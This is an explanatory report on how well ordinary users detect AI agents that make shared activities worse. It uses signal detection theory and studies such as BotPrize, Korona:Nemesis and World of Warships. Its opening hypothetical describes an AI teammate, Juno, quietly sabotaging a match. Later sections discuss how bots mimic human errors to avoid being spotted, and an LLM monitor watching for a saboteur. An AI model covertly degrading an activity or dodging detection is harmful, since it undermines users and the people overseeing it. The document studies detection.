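# How reliably ordinary users can tell when an AI agent is degrading a shared experience

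## How noticing is measured, and what counts as degradation

AI agents now take part in activities that people used to share only with one another, such as online matches, discussion threads and group chats. An agent can make such an activity worse, either through a fault in its training or because somebody instructed it to. The closest witnesses are the ordinary users taking part, who have no training in evaluating AI. If they reliably noticed the problem, their complaints could alert whoever runs the agent. Researchers have mostly studied whether people can tell that a participant is an AI at all, which is a separate question but easily confused with this one.

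One example is a five-a-side online shooter in which each team guards a flag. Four players on one team are people. The fifth, Juno, is an AI agent that plays badly in ways that are easy to overlook. It reaches fights a few seconds late, picks up ammunition it does not need, and wanders off when the flag needs guarding. The team loses a match it would probably have won otherwise.

Marta notices that Juno's aim moves too smoothly for a human and correctly concludes that Juno is a bot, but she also thinks Juno is the best player on the team. Owen senses that the match is going wrong but blames Raj, who is new to the game. Ines reports Juno for throwing the match but thinks Juno is a bored teenager. Raj notices nothing during the match. When a moderator later tells him that somebody sabotaged the team and asks who, he thinks back and names Juno. Like Ines, he assumes Juno is human.

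Marta succeeds only at identity detection, which is telling whether a participant is an AI or a human. Owen succeeds at harm detection, because he can tell that something is making the activity worse, but he fails at attribution, which is naming the participant or cause responsible. Raj attributes the harm correctly but didn't detect it himself. Ines succeeds at both harm detection and attribution but is wrong about whether Juno is an AI or a human.

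Ines's mistaken report is more useful than Marta's correct observation to the company that put Juno in the match, because the company already knows that Juno is a bot and needs to hear that it is losing matches. Marta's observation becomes more useful if an outsider secretly planted the agent, because then nobody with the power to remove it knows that it is there.

### Worse than what?

Degradation is a measurable worsening of the activity for the people in it, whether or not they notice. Measuring it requires a comparison with the same activity without the agent, or with a well-behaved agent in its place. Teams often lose anyway, so one lost match is very weak evidence, but comparing a few hundred matches with Juno to a few hundred without could provide much stronger evidence. Degradation does not depend on intent, since a beginner like Raj may also lower his team's chances without any misconduct.

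An AI's presence is not evidence of degradation either. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) assigned 221 students to nine online discussion threads, some with only people and some with AI participants. In the human-only threads, 63% of the students who posted got no reply, compared with 27% or 21% in threads with AI, depending on the type of agent. The students' own posts were also more varied in threads with AI, with an average similarity in meaning of about 0.30, compared with 0.40 in human-only threads. Students in threads with one of the two types of agent felt more "heard" (5.1 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale).

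By those measures the AI was an improvement, though the first is slightly inflated because it includes the agents' own replies. With that same type of agent, students replied to one another less often, 0.35 times each compared with 0.48. Someone running the forum to help students get to know each other might reasonably call that a degradation. Whether a change counts as degradation depends on what the activity is for, so an evaluator has to settle that before asking whether anyone noticed.

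### Hits, false alarms and d′

When observers judge a large number of players, some of them culprits and most of them innocent, the standard tool for scoring their judgments is signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lays out the theory for uses as different as jury verdicts and factory inspection. It starts from the hit rate, which is the share of culprits that observers flag, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent players they flag.

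The theory explains both proportions by assuming that every player gives some impression of suspiciousness, and that the observer accuses a player when that impression passes a threshold. Saboteurs look more suspicious than honest players on average, but the two groups overlap because saboteurs play normally much of the time and honest players do odd things. In games the overlap can be large. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) lists the variety of human play among the main obstacles to judging who is human, and cites an analysis in which weak players stood out as statistical outliers among experts.

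An observer who lowers the threshold catches more culprits and accuses more innocents, without having become any better at telling them apart. This general readiness or reluctance to accuse is response bias. Sensitivity is how well the observer separates the two groups, whatever the threshold, and the usual measure of it is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. If observers flagged 70% of culprits and 20% of innocents, z(0.70) would be 0.524 and z(0.20) would be −0.842, and d′, the difference between them, would be about 1.37. A d′ of zero means that observers cannot tell culprits from innocents. The formula assumes that observers' impressions of culprits and of innocents follow bell curves of equal width.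 Simple yes-or-no answers can't test this assumption, so small differences in d′ deserve little weight.

Leaving out the false-alarm rate can make a null result look like a success. After the student discussions, Chakraborty and colleagues asked everyone whether they thought someone in their thread had been an AI. In the two conditions with an AI, 66% and 64% said yes, but so did 61% in the human-only threads. Most students therefore suspected an AI whether or not one was present, and they had almost no ability to tell the difference (d′ of about 0.13 and 0.08). With about 70 questionnaires per condition, gaps this small are well within chance.

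The response options can also affect measured detection rates. In an experiment with hidden AI teammates, *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), participants could answer "not sure" and did so in 16.7% of their judgments. They called human teammates AI in 27.6% of cases. If participants had to choose between "human" and "AI" when unsure, both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate might change, even if they perceived the same things.

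Stakes also affect the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov cite work on juries in which the definition of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty from innocent. Jurors also wanted less evidence when the penalty was light. Similarly, players would probably be less willing to press a report button if they believed it got people banned rather than only muted.

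### Why most accusations can be wrong

A d′ of 1.37 is fairly good. But if those same observers judged 1,000 players, 2% of whom misbehave, they would flag 14 of the 20 who misbehave and 196 of the 980 who don't. Only 14 of the 210 accusations, about 7%, would be correct.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, apply to people judging whether videos are fake. Writing H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate and p for the base rate (the share of players who really are culprits):

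share of accusations that are right = H·p / (H·p + F·(1 − p))

If the hit rate H equals the false-alarm rate F, the fraction of accusations that are correct equals p, the share of players who are culprits, so accusations from someone with no sensitivity are no more accurate than picking names at random. With a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, most accusations are right only when culprits make up more than about 22% of the players, and few games or forums would last long with that many.

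A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The table compares three invented groups of observers who have the same d′ of 1.37 but different thresholds, with each group judging the same 1,000 players.

| Threshold for accusing | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Culprits flagged (of 20) | Innocents flagged (of 980) | Accusations that are right | All judgments that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
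| High | 16.9% | 1% | 3 | 10 | 26% | 97% |
| Middling | 70% | 20% | 14 | 196 | 7% | 80% |
| Low | 90% | 46.6% | 18 | 457 | 4% | 54% |

Plain accuracy, shown in the last column, is close to useless here. It ranges from 54% to 97% even though all three groups are equally able to tell culprits from innocents. An observer who never accused anybody would score 98%, higher than any of the groups. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) faced the same problem in *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs*, which tested language models, rather than people, as monitors for a saboteur in a trivia team. Where benign cases dominated, they reported recall (another name for the hit rate) and the false-alarm rate instead of accuracy.

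The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of players judged in a match. Suppose one of ten players judges the other nine, all innocent, with a false-alarm rate of 20%. If the judgments are independent, the chance of accusing at least one of them is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%.

The accusations are still useful. Culprits are more than three times as common among the 210 flagged players as among all 1,000, so a moderator's time is far better spent taking a second, stricter look at the 210 than looking at everyone. Radiologists adopted a similar two-step process after a radiologist's 1949 address drew attention to how often they disagreed about the same X-ray. They first read every image with a low threshold, then re-read the positives with a high one. Combining many users' votes may further raise the odds that a flagged player is a culprit, provided the voters do not all make the same mistake.

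### Looking for it, and just noticing

Raj named Juno only after a moderator told him there was a saboteur. A prompt like that directs the listener's attention to the right thing, raises their estimate of p, and makes an accusation less awkward. Ordinary users in the middle of a match get no such prompt, so when experimenters ask "which of these is the bot?", the hit rate is weak evidence of how many people would have remarked on the bot unasked.

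Lewis and colleagues tested both conditions, using deepfake videos from a few years ago rather than agents. Their 1,093 British participants watched five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. For some, all five were genuine; for others, the fourth was a fake. Without a warning, 32.9% of those who saw the fake reported something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only real footage, which puts sensitivity at about zero. People who already knew about deepfakes reported oddities more often, but the presence of a fake made no clear difference to how often they did so. Their knowledge seems to have made them more willing to report something odd without making them better at detecting fakes.

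A third group heard in advance that at least one clip was fake. Now 21.6% picked out the fake and nothing else, while 45% accused more than one clip, and so at least one genuine one. Among those who named a single clip, 39% named the right one, where blind guessing among five would give 20%. The warning, then, brought out some real ability along with a good deal of misplaced suspicion. (The questions differed between the groups, so the percentages do not compare directly.)

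In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) studied unprompted suspicion in a real service. They used a language model to search 75,777 WhatsApp conversations from an Indian crisis helpline for moments when a client suspected the counsellor of being an AI. Human counsellors staffed the line and its policy barred them from using AI in chats, so nearly all such suspicions were false alarms. A few may have had some basis, since many conversations opened with messages marked as automated, and a counsellor might have broken the rule. Clients voiced suspicion in 1.5% of conversations, compared with the 61% of students who said "AI" when a questionnaire asked them. The two groups have little in common, so prompting cannot explain the whole gap. Some clients surely also had suspicions they didn't voice. Stanislaw and Todorov make a similar point about old experiments in which people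 seemed slow to perceive swear words. The participants may have perceived the words perfectly well but hesitated to report them because a mistake would be embarrassing.

What prompted the clients' suspicions is more informative than how many clients had them. The suspicions were associated with unanswered questions (231 cases) and with replies that were repetitive (188), impersonal (161) or slow (110). Shah and colleagues note that heavy traffic, counsellors juggling several chats and standard intake scripts could all produce these patterns. If so, many clients correctly sensed that the conversation was going badly but wrongly blamed a machine, much as Owen wrongly blamed Raj. The rate of suspicion also roughly tripled, from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025, even though the line had introduced no AI counsellors.

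### The imitation game and indirect evidence

Much of the research on people and bots descends from a design in which participants are told to judge who is who. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to say which is which. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

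In the usual modern version, the interrogator knows that one of two partners is a machine and has to pick it out, so a tendency to accuse cannot inflate the score. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, 70% correct corresponds to a d′ of √2 × z(0.70), or about 0.74. That is a little over half the sensitivity of the invented observers above, and the interrogator also has the advantage of a base rate of one in two.

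In *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots*, Hingston (2009) adapted the Turing test to a shooter game, in a contest called BotPrize, and made clear that it tests the ability to appear human. He also gave a reason to expect some connection between detection and harm. Superhuman bots are frustrating to play against and repetitive bots are easy to exploit, and both flaws also reveal that the player is a bot. This seems right for clumsy bots, but it doesn't apply to Juno. Juno's late arrivals harm the team but look like something any tired human might do, and the smooth aim that reveals it as a machine helps the team.

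A direct test of harm detection would put a damaging agent into some sessions and a harmless one into others, let people play or talk for their own reasons, and record any unprompted complaints and whom they were about. Few such tests have been run on ordinary users. Most of the evidence comes from studies that ask people to spot bots, or from complaints in live services, where nobody knows for certain how many of the complaints were justified.

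## BotPrize: judging bots in Unreal Tournament, 2008 to 2014

Hingston first ran BotPrize, his version of the Turing test, in December 2008 at a conference in Perth. Research teams entered bots for *Unreal Tournament 2004*, a commercial shooter in which players score points by killing one another in a three-dimensional arena and return to life a few seconds after dying. The sponsor, the games company 2K Australia, offered A$7,000 for a bot that could pass as human. The contest ran every year until 2012 and once more in 2014.

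### The first contest

Five judges, five human players and five bots took part. In each of five rounds, every judge played a ten-minute free-for-all against one human and one bot, meeting each human and each bot once over the five rounds. To remove easy giveaways, Hingston made all the characters look alike, gave them random names such as "player265" and disabled chat. He also cut weapon damage to a fifth of its normal level so that judges had time to watch their opponents. The human players were computer science students of moderate skill. Hingston told them to play as they normally would and offered them a small cash prize.

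After each round, the judges rated both opponents on a five-step scale from 0 (a not very humanlike bot) to 4 (a human). A bot needed the top rating from four of the five judges to pass. None did, and all five humans had higher average ratings (2.8 to 4) than any of the bots (0.4 to 2.4). But two bots, AMIS and ISC, each got the top rating from two judges, as did two of the humans.

In Hingston's totals, if any rating below the top one counts as calling a player a bot, the judges correctly identified bots in 20 of 25 cases (80%) and mistook humans for bots in 8 of 25 (32%). That gives a rough sensitivity estimate (d′) of about 1.3. The task was somewhat easier because the judges knew that each pair consisted of one human and one bot and could compare the two directly.

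The judges were also far from ordinary users. The panel was a game designer who used to be an AI researcher, an expert player, the chief operating officer of a games company, a project manager at a defence contractor, and David Fogel, a prominent AI researcher. Four of the five were keen and proficient players, and four knew something about AI.

An earlier test with judges who only watched had produced a similar d′. As Hingston recounts, Laird and Duchi recorded matches of the shooter *Quake* from the players' points of view, some with humans playing and some with bots. Eight judges of varying skill watched the tapes, three to a tape. They were right in only 27 of 48 judgments of bots but in 16 of 18 judgments of humans. That is a hit rate of 56% and a false-alarm rate of 11%, for a d′ of about 1.4. So the two groups of judges may have been about equally good at separating bots from humans,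 but the *Quake* viewers were much more reluctant to call anyone a bot. The samples are small enough that either d′ could be off by about 0.8.

### What gave the bots away

Hingston asked the judges for comments and checked which of their reasons had led them to the right answer. Getting stuck on walls or in corners, low aggression, and the absence of behaviours such as dodging always pointed to a bot. High aggression, good tactics and adapting to the opponent almost always pointed to a human. One judge, John Wiese, deliberately tested for adaptation. He found a trick specific to that map that let him evade the bots, but the humans worked out what he was doing and countered it.

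Skill was a much worse guide. The judges seem to have expected bots to aim perfectly but make poor decisions, so they sometimes doubted that a very good opponent was human. One complained that a student "seemed too fast and perfect". Fogel, who considered himself a terrible player, beat a bot and concluded that it could not be human, since any human should have beaten him. He was right, but the same reasoning would have led him to mistake a beginner like Raj for a bot.

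Judges also tried to identify bots by their predictability and were often wrong. One judge suspected a human player of being a bot because he "ran in perfect circles around me".

The programmers had planned for these expectations. The makers of AMIS, the bot with the highest rating, first built the strongest fighter they could. They then made it occasionally stop moving mid-fight or fail to jump when jumping would have saved it, and they left its aim at distant moving targets imperfect. Most of the other teams also added some randomness or error, and Hingston counts both among the tricks that worked best on the judges.

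One false accusation came from a quirk of the contest software. The expert player, Cam Atkinson, used a special move to make himself invisible and decided that an opponent who kept following him must be a bot. The opponent was a human who could probably still see Atkinson's name, because the modified game kept displaying it above the invisible character. Atkinson's reasoning was sensible, but he did not know what the other player could see.

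These cues may not apply to other games, or even to other players of the same game. Laird and Duchi had found that aiming skill and decision speed affected how human a bot seemed but aggression did not, which is nearly the reverse of the BotPrize result. Hingston suggests that skill mattered more in Laird and Duchi's test because it included a wider range of skill levels.

The 2009 contest had similar results to the first. Each bot fooled one judge, and every human again had a higher average rating than every bot. Hingston had altered some of the weapons without telling the competitors how. One weapon now froze its target to the floor for thirty seconds. Humans quickly learned to freeze an opponent and then switch to a normal weapon, and the judges and human players listed the ability to use the altered weapons as one sign that a player was human.

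### The judging gun

Separate rooms, coordinated rounds and rating forms made the contest laborious to run, so Hingston moved the judging into the game for 2010, as described in *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (2010). Every player, human or bot, carried a special gun with two firing modes, one for shooting bots and one for shooting humans. If the shooter used the right mode, the target died and the shooter earned 10 points, compared with 1 for an ordinary kill. Using the wrong mode killed the shooter and lost them 10 points. Each player could judge each opponent only once. The two modes looked and sounded the same, so bystanders could not tell what the shooter had decided.

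Human players replaced the panel of judges, judging one another and the bots as they played. A player's humanness rating became the share of "human" verdicts among the judgments of that player. Someone who is right with probability p gains 20p − 10 points per shot on average. Guessing at random therefore gains nothing on average, while being right 60% of the time gains two points per shot, as much as two ordinary kills.

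Hingston hoped that this would make judging a natural part of play, but it also changed how people played. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, who entered a bot from the University of Texas, reported in *Botprize 2010* that human players liked to watch others from rooftops or through a sniper's scope before judging them. In a normal match, players have little reason to stand near an opponent without shooting. Watching quietly became typical human behavior because the humans were judging, and the Texas team later gave its bot a module for standing back and observing. The players were no longer quite ordinary users of the game, even if some had no special training.

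In 2010, the bots that come with the game, included for comparison, were rated more human than all five competing bots, which researchers had built to look human. The built-in bots had a humanness rating of 35.4%, while the competing bots ranged from 9.3% to 31.8% and the seven human entries from 35.5% to 80%. Neither the built-in bots nor the best competing bot ever used the judging gun. Schrum and colleagues concluded that a bot does better not to judge at all than to judge wrongly.

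*UT^2* (2012), a set of slides the same team presented before the 2012 contest, still listed the built-in bots as the most human of the bots. The team asked whether judging changes the game, and whether the software competitors had to use to control their bots was holding the bots back. If it was, some of what the judges noticed may have been a handicap imposed by the contest.

The organisers later made the gun harmless. According to the rules quoted in TechRaptor's *Unreal Turing Test Botprize Teaches Us Advanced NPC Behaviour*, a shot attached a tag reading "BOT" or "HUMAN", which the shooter could see and could reverse at any time, so players could correct a guess as they saw more. But they no longer learned whether they had been right. In 2010 they had found out at once, because the gun killed either the target or the shooter.

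With either version of the gun, the server recorded the judgments but not the reasons for them. Schrum and colleagues wrote in *UT^2* (2011) that the recordings from 2010 were full of judgments an outsider would struggle to understand. They suggested taking judges through a video of their own play and asking what they had been thinking. A later French contest had its judges fill in report forms.

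### How the two winning bots worked

In 2012 two bots passed the 50% mark that the organisers had set for the main prize. One was the Texas team's bot, UT^2.

UT^2 checks a list of modules in order of priority many times a match, and the first module whose condition holds decides what the bot does next. Getting unstuck comes first because being stuck is a clear sign of a bot. Picking up important items and good weapons comes next, followed by judging, observing, fighting and finally exploring.

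The team evolved a neural network for fighting. It started with very simple networks, had them fight the game's built-in bots, kept the most successful and made random changes to them, repeating this over many generations. Success meant dealing damage, avoiding damage and not bumping into walls. Because these goals conflict, the algorithm compared networks on each goal separately instead of combining the goals into a single score. It favoured networks that were not dominated, meaning that no other network did at least as well on all three goals and better on at least one.

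Evolution alone would have produced inhumanly good aim, so the team made the bot shoot less accurately when it or its target was moving and when the target was far away. They also blocked odd-looking moves such as backing into a wall. Schrum told UT Austin News, in *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary*, that people with a grudge will chase an enemy even when doing so is not in their interests, and that the team could imitate this behavior.

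The bot copied much of its movement around the map from people. The team recorded human players exploring each level alone and stored their paths by location. When UT^2 was stuck or had no higher-priority action, it followed a recorded path near its position. In the team's tests, the bot spent the least time stuck when it used the recordings both for exploring and for getting free. The method works only on levels with recordings.

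The other winner, MirrorBot, copied people during the match itself. Polceanu argued in *MirrorBot* (2013) that this imitation made the bot seem more human. *Optimising Humanness*, by Mora, Gutiérrez-Rodríguez and Fernández-Leiva, describes how the bot worked. MirrorBot treated every opponent as peaceful until that opponent shot at it. When it met a peaceful opponent, it recorded their aiming, movement, jumping, crouching, firing and choice of weapon, and replayed these as a mirror image while keeping a constant distance. With its original settings, it imitated an opponent for about eight seconds, with a delay of about a tenth of a second.

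Polceanu designed the bot to copy the movements of an opponent who wasn't attacking, because such an opponent was probably a human judge. The contest gave players an unusual reason to stop fighting and investigate, and those who did saw a character that responded to every test by copying their own movements. In an ordinary match, few people would stop shooting long enough to see this.

### Were the bots more human than humans?

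In 2012, MirrorBot received a humanness rating of 52.2% and UT^2 received 51.9%. The next bot, ICE-CIG2012, received 36.0%, and the human players averaged about 40%. HuffPost UK, in *BotPrize 2012* (2012), said that the bots had seemed "more human than human". GamesBeat, in *How Unreal Tournament bots passed the Turing test*, wrote that the bots scored higher than any human contestant.

GamesBeat was probably wrong about that. The university announced only that UT^2 was more humanlike than half the humans it competed against.

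The scores also rest on very few judgments. *BotPrize 2012 Champion* reports that MirrorBot received 23 judgments and UT^2 received 27, so judges called them human 12 and 14 times. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 33% to 71% for MirrorBot and from about 34% to 69% for UT^2. Both ranges include the 40% human average and the third-placed bot's 36.0%. If one judgment of each winner had gone the other way, neither would have reached 50%. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the judgments as independent, although the same few people made all of them. Miikkulainen insisted to UT Austin News that the result was not a fluke, and UT^2 had also won a warm-up contest the month before. That supports the claim that UT^2 was a good bot, but not the claim that it seemed more human than the human players.

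The low human average deserves as much attention as the high bot scores. Judges called humans bots about 60% of the time. They called the six competing bots "bot" about 66% of the time, averaged over all six. Converting such figures to d′ allows a rough comparison with the earlier tests:

| Test | Bots called bots | Humans called bots | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laird and Duchi's *Quake* tapes | 56% | 11% | 1.4 |
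| BotPrize 2008 | 80% | 32% | 1.3 |
| BotPrize 2010 | 78% | 50% | 0.8 |
| BotPrize 2012 | 66% | 60% | 0.2 |

The figures for 2010 and 2012 give each player's score equal weight and exclude the built-in bots. The rules, judges and human players changed along with the bots, so the decline can't be attributed to better programming alone. Still, by 2012 players could hardly tell the competing bots from human players, even though they were looking for bots throughout.

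Their readiness to say "bot" made sense. GamesBeat describes a final with four humans, four built-in bots and six competing bots. If all of them shared an arena, ten of each human's thirteen opponents were bots, and a player who couldn't tell the two apart would do best by calling every opponent a bot. A human could therefore score 40% without playing like a bot.

A fixed pass mark of 50% is a poor test because response bias shifts everyone's score. A bot's score means little unless it is compared with those of the humans in the same matches. The game's built-in bots would be another useful comparison, since they outscored every competing bot in 2010, but the final 2012 scores that Schrum and colleagues list do not include them. It is therefore unclear whether the two prizewinners seemed any more human than the built-in bots.

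### Players and spectators in 2014

After a year off, the contest returned in 2014 with a second group of judges. Players still tagged one another during matches, but now, as Conscious Entities explained in *The bots are back in town…* (2014), a crowd of people also watched selected videos afterwards and gave their own verdicts. The organisers gave the two groups equal weight:

humanness = 0.5 × players' verdict + 0.5 × crowd's verdict

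MirrorBot won again, with a combined score just under 0.5. TechRaptor reported that this was only three percentage points below the top human, so even the most convincing human can't have scored much above 50%. NizorBot, whose makers used human experts to guide its evolution, came second.

The combined score doesn't show whether players or spectators are better at spotting bots, because it could be the same whether the two groups agreed or disagreed sharply. There are reasons to expect either group to do better. Players can test an opponent, as Wiese did in 2008, but are also busy trying to stay alive, while spectators can concentrate but see only what the clip shows. MirrorBot's imitation should work best on the player it is copying, though a spectator who sees both characters might well notice the mirroring.

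Mora and colleagues later ran a test with spectators alone. They put seven 20-second clips online, each showing two players fighting, and 61 volunteers said whether one, both or neither was human. This time NizorBot came first, with 46.7% of the possible votes for "human", and MirrorBot got 38.5%. The gap is ten votes out of 122 and could easily be chance, though the reversal fits the idea that imitation works less well on spectators. An answer of "not sure" counted as a vote against the bot being human. Mora and colleagues give no matching score for the humans in the clips, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. They suspected that the clips were too short and did not show the players from the best angle.

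### Spotting a bot and noticing harm

BotPrize judges were not asked whether an opponent was making the match worse. That would have been hard to judge because everyone played for themselves. An opponent who wanders off or misses easy shots helps the other players in such a match, whereas in a team game a teammate who does so may lose the game for the whole side.

The 2008 bot Underdog was the contest's closest example of a malfunctioning agent. A bug from last-minute tuning made it jump on the spot so much that onlookers nicknamed it "the hoppy bot". Judges noticed the jumping too, and Underdog got the lowest rating of all. So people do notice an obvious mechanical fault. But the judges took the hopping as evidence about whether Underdog was a human or a bot, and they had no reason to consider whether it was spoiling anyone's game.

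Faults that resemble human error can make a bot seem more human. The makers of AMIS got it rated as human partly by having it freeze in fights and miss shots. If people react as the 2008 judges did, lapses like Juno's will have the same effect, and anyone who notices the harm will be more likely to put it down to inexperience.

A bot that seems human does not necessarily make the game better. Hingston cites an experiment he ran with Soni in which players found bots trained on human play both more humanlike and more fun. But Steve Polge, lead programmer at the company that created *Unreal Tournament*, told MIT Technology Review that "humans can be pretty annoying and obnoxious opponents" and that developers don't always want bots to play like people.

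Whether players believe their opponent is human can also directly affect their enjoyment. In a study that Hingston describes, people enjoyed a role-playing game more when they thought their opponent was human than when they thought it was a computer, though everyone was playing the computer. Players who spot a bot and then complain about the match may therefore be reacting to the discovery rather than to anything the bot did.

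Imitation of the kind MirrorBot used can harm activities that depend on cooperation. In *Machine Impostors Can Avoid Human Detection* (2023), Müller and colleagues had people communicate without language and judge whether they were dealing with a human or a bot. Bots that imitated past interactions could escape detection, and they disrupted the stable conventions people were forming with one another.

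## Three studies of whether players recognise bots

BotPrize players knew there were bots in the arena and had to look for them. In two later studies, players were asked about bots only after a match, which is closer to ordinary play. In a third, a large number of people watched recordings instead of playing.

### Copies of real players in Korona:Nemesis

When a player loses connection during an online match, some games substitute a bot, and players often complain that it plays badly. In *Bot or not?* (2020), Pfau, Smeddinck and colleagues tested a bot that copies the habits of the player it replaces. They built a fighting game, *Korona:Nemesis*, and released it on the online PC game shop Steam without telling players that it was part of a study.

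*Deep Player Behavior Modeling* (Pfau, 2021) describes the game and the copying in detail. Four players shoot projectiles at one another, each made of one of seven elements, and the last player alive wins the round. The elements beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. Water puts out fire, for example, and steel reflects lightning. Good players watch what is flying towards them and what their opponents have ready, and choose their own element accordingly.

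The software recorded each player's choices (attacking with an element, switching to one, or jumping) along with 24 values describing the situation at that moment. After every round, it trained a small neural network for each player on that player's choices so far. The network took in the 24 values, passed them through two layers of ten units, and gave a probability for each of nine actions. Training started from random settings and adjusted them over 1,000 passes through the data to bring the predictions closer to the player's actual choices. This took about two seconds on average. The software held back a fifth of the choices for testing, and the networks predicted 82% of these correctly on average, though accuracy varied widely between networks.

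Once a copy took over, it fed the current situation into the network and picked an action according to the probabilities. Simple hand-written rules controlled its movement. The rule-based bots that Pfau used for comparison moved the same way but chose their elements at random, so the two kinds of bot could differ only in what they did and when.

At a random point between rounds 5 and 15 of a 20-round match, the software replaced one person with their copy. That person carried on in a duplicate of the match, where bots had replaced the other three players. Random bots filled empty places when fewer than four people turned up, and stood in for anyone whose copy was not ready. After the match, players were asked which of the others had been bots, and 312 people answered over four weeks.

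Players flagged 154 of 229 random bots (67%) and 10 of 78 humans (13%), for a d′ of about 1.6. But they flagged only 9 of 62 copies (15%), for a d′ of about 0.1. Overall, 94% of their accusations were right because nearly four in five of the characters they judged were bots. The share would not be that high in a game where bots are rare.

The result for the copies is uncertain because there were so few judgments. The true detection rate for copies could still be more than ten points above the rate for humans. The copies also had an advantage over many of the random bots, which had been there from the start. Each copy took over a character that a human had been playing for several rounds, so players had less time to notice it and had already seen the character behave like a person.

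Three players said they had been talking to a friend in the same match. When the software moved one friend to the duplicate match, the two were suddenly describing different games. They noticed the swap mainly because of this, rather than because of anything the copy did.

Pfau also ran a small laboratory pilot in which seven people each played a match. Experimenters controlled the other characters until a copy replaced one of them. When asked, without mentioning bots, whether they had noticed anything strange, all seven players said no. When asked whether there had been a bot, four had not spotted one and three mistook a human for one. Yet when asked how to recognise a bot, they said that bots usually play badly or predictably.

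Only the study's optional questionnaire, which 24 players filled in, came close to testing whether players could detect harm. It asked whether anybody had suddenly started playing better, worse or more predictably. Players who had spotted a substitution were more likely than others to say that someone "suddenly behaved differently", but the two groups gave similar answers about better, worse or more predictable play. There may have been nothing to notice, since the copies were meant to play about as well as the originals.

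The random bots probably made matches worse, though the field study did not test this. In an earlier study with the same game, players enjoyed fighting a copy of themselves more than fighting a random bot. If that also holds in four-player matches, the bots that people could spot were also the ones that made matches less enjoyable.

### One battle in World of Warships

Łupkowski and Krajewska (2018), in *Immersion level and bot player identification in a multiplayer online game*, took their design from Michael Mauldin, who had put a chatbot into a text-based online game in the 1990s. Players there assumed everyone was a person and gave the chatbot the benefit of the doubt until it made a serious blunder. Łupkowski and Krajewska suspected that players who were more immersed in the game would be even more generous and so make more mistakes.

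The study used *World of Warships*, a naval game in which a team of humans fights either another human team or a team of only bots. None of the 30 subjects had played it before. Half were experienced players of other games, and half played rarely or never. Each came to the laboratory alone, trained, and then fought for about ten minutes. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about immersion, with one extra question about whether they had played against bots or humans.

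The experienced group was right 73% of the time and the casual group 53%, a difference well within chance for groups of 15. The errors were of different kinds. Experienced players recognised all seven human teams but took four of the eight bot teams for humans, so they gave their opponents the benefit of the doubt much as Mauldin's players had. Casual players called five of eight human teams bots and three of seven bot teams human, which is no better than guessing. (Those counts add up to eight errors, while the reported percentage implies seven.)

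Łupkowski and Krajewska concluded that the results did not confirm their hypothesis about immersion, but their test could hardly have confirmed it. It compared accuracy between the two experience groups rather than between more and less immersed players, and the two groups were about equally immersed (average scores of 96 and 98 out of 135). Whether more immersed players are worse at spotting bots remains open.

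The interviews suggest that a simpler obstacle was lack of attention. Several players had concentrated on steering and aiming and had little attention left for how the other team behaved. One said, "No communication, I was just shooting." Among those who had formed an impression, some thought that a chaotic enemy team must be human, since bots would be organised, while others took the same chaos as proof of bots. The experienced players were more confident in their answers and were often surprised to learn that they were wrong.

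### Judging recorded movement

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) had people watch a game instead of playing it, so that playing would not distract them. They recruited 192 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each of them six pairs of short videos. In each pair, a human guided a character across the map of a 3D action game to a target in one video, and an AI agent did so in the other. The judges chose the video that looked more like human navigation, explained why, and said how certain they were. An earlier group of researchers had devised this procedure, the Human Navigation Turing Test, and built two agents that failed it.

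Both of those agents had learned by trial and error, with a numerical reward for approaching and reaching the target and a small penalty for every step. Milani and colleagues saw them swing the camera wildly, run into walls and sometimes move oddly slowly. The researchers then trained a new agent with a penalty for each of these habits, and let it turn in smaller increments.

The median judge picked out the human in five of six pairs when the comparison was with either of the older agents, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.4. The median fell to three of six, the same as guessing, for the new agent. Milani and colleagues counted this as a pass because the 95% confidence interval for the median included 50%. However, a median of scores out of six is a coarse measure and could hide a slight ability to tell the two apart. Everyone who judged a given agent saw the same six pairs, so an unusually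 good or bad recording would have affected all the scores for that agent.

All three agents reached the target in about 12 seconds on average. The jerky movement that exposed the older agents did not slow them down, so any of the three would have been equally useful to a team that needed an item fetched. The judges detected a difference in style, as Marta did when she noticed Juno's smooth aim.

Milani and colleagues sorted 395 of the explanations by reason. The most common reasons were how smoothly the character moved, how it responded to its surroundings, and whether it seemed to have a goal. Some people went only on a feeling, and others compared what they saw with how they would play.

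Judges who got more than 80% of their answers right mentioned smoothness about as often as the rest, but were more likely to treat smooth movement as human. Less accurate judges more often treated it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly. They also put more weight on how the character dealt with its surroundings. One of them thought a human would take the easiest route, and so chose the AI as the human because its route was more obvious.

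Smooth movement is not a reliable sign of a human. It worked as a cue because the older agents were jerky, and as Milani and colleagues point out, it stops working once somebody trains an agent to move smoothly. Many of the accurate judges had presumably watched one of the jerky agents, so their better scores may be due as much to what they saw as to how they reasoned.

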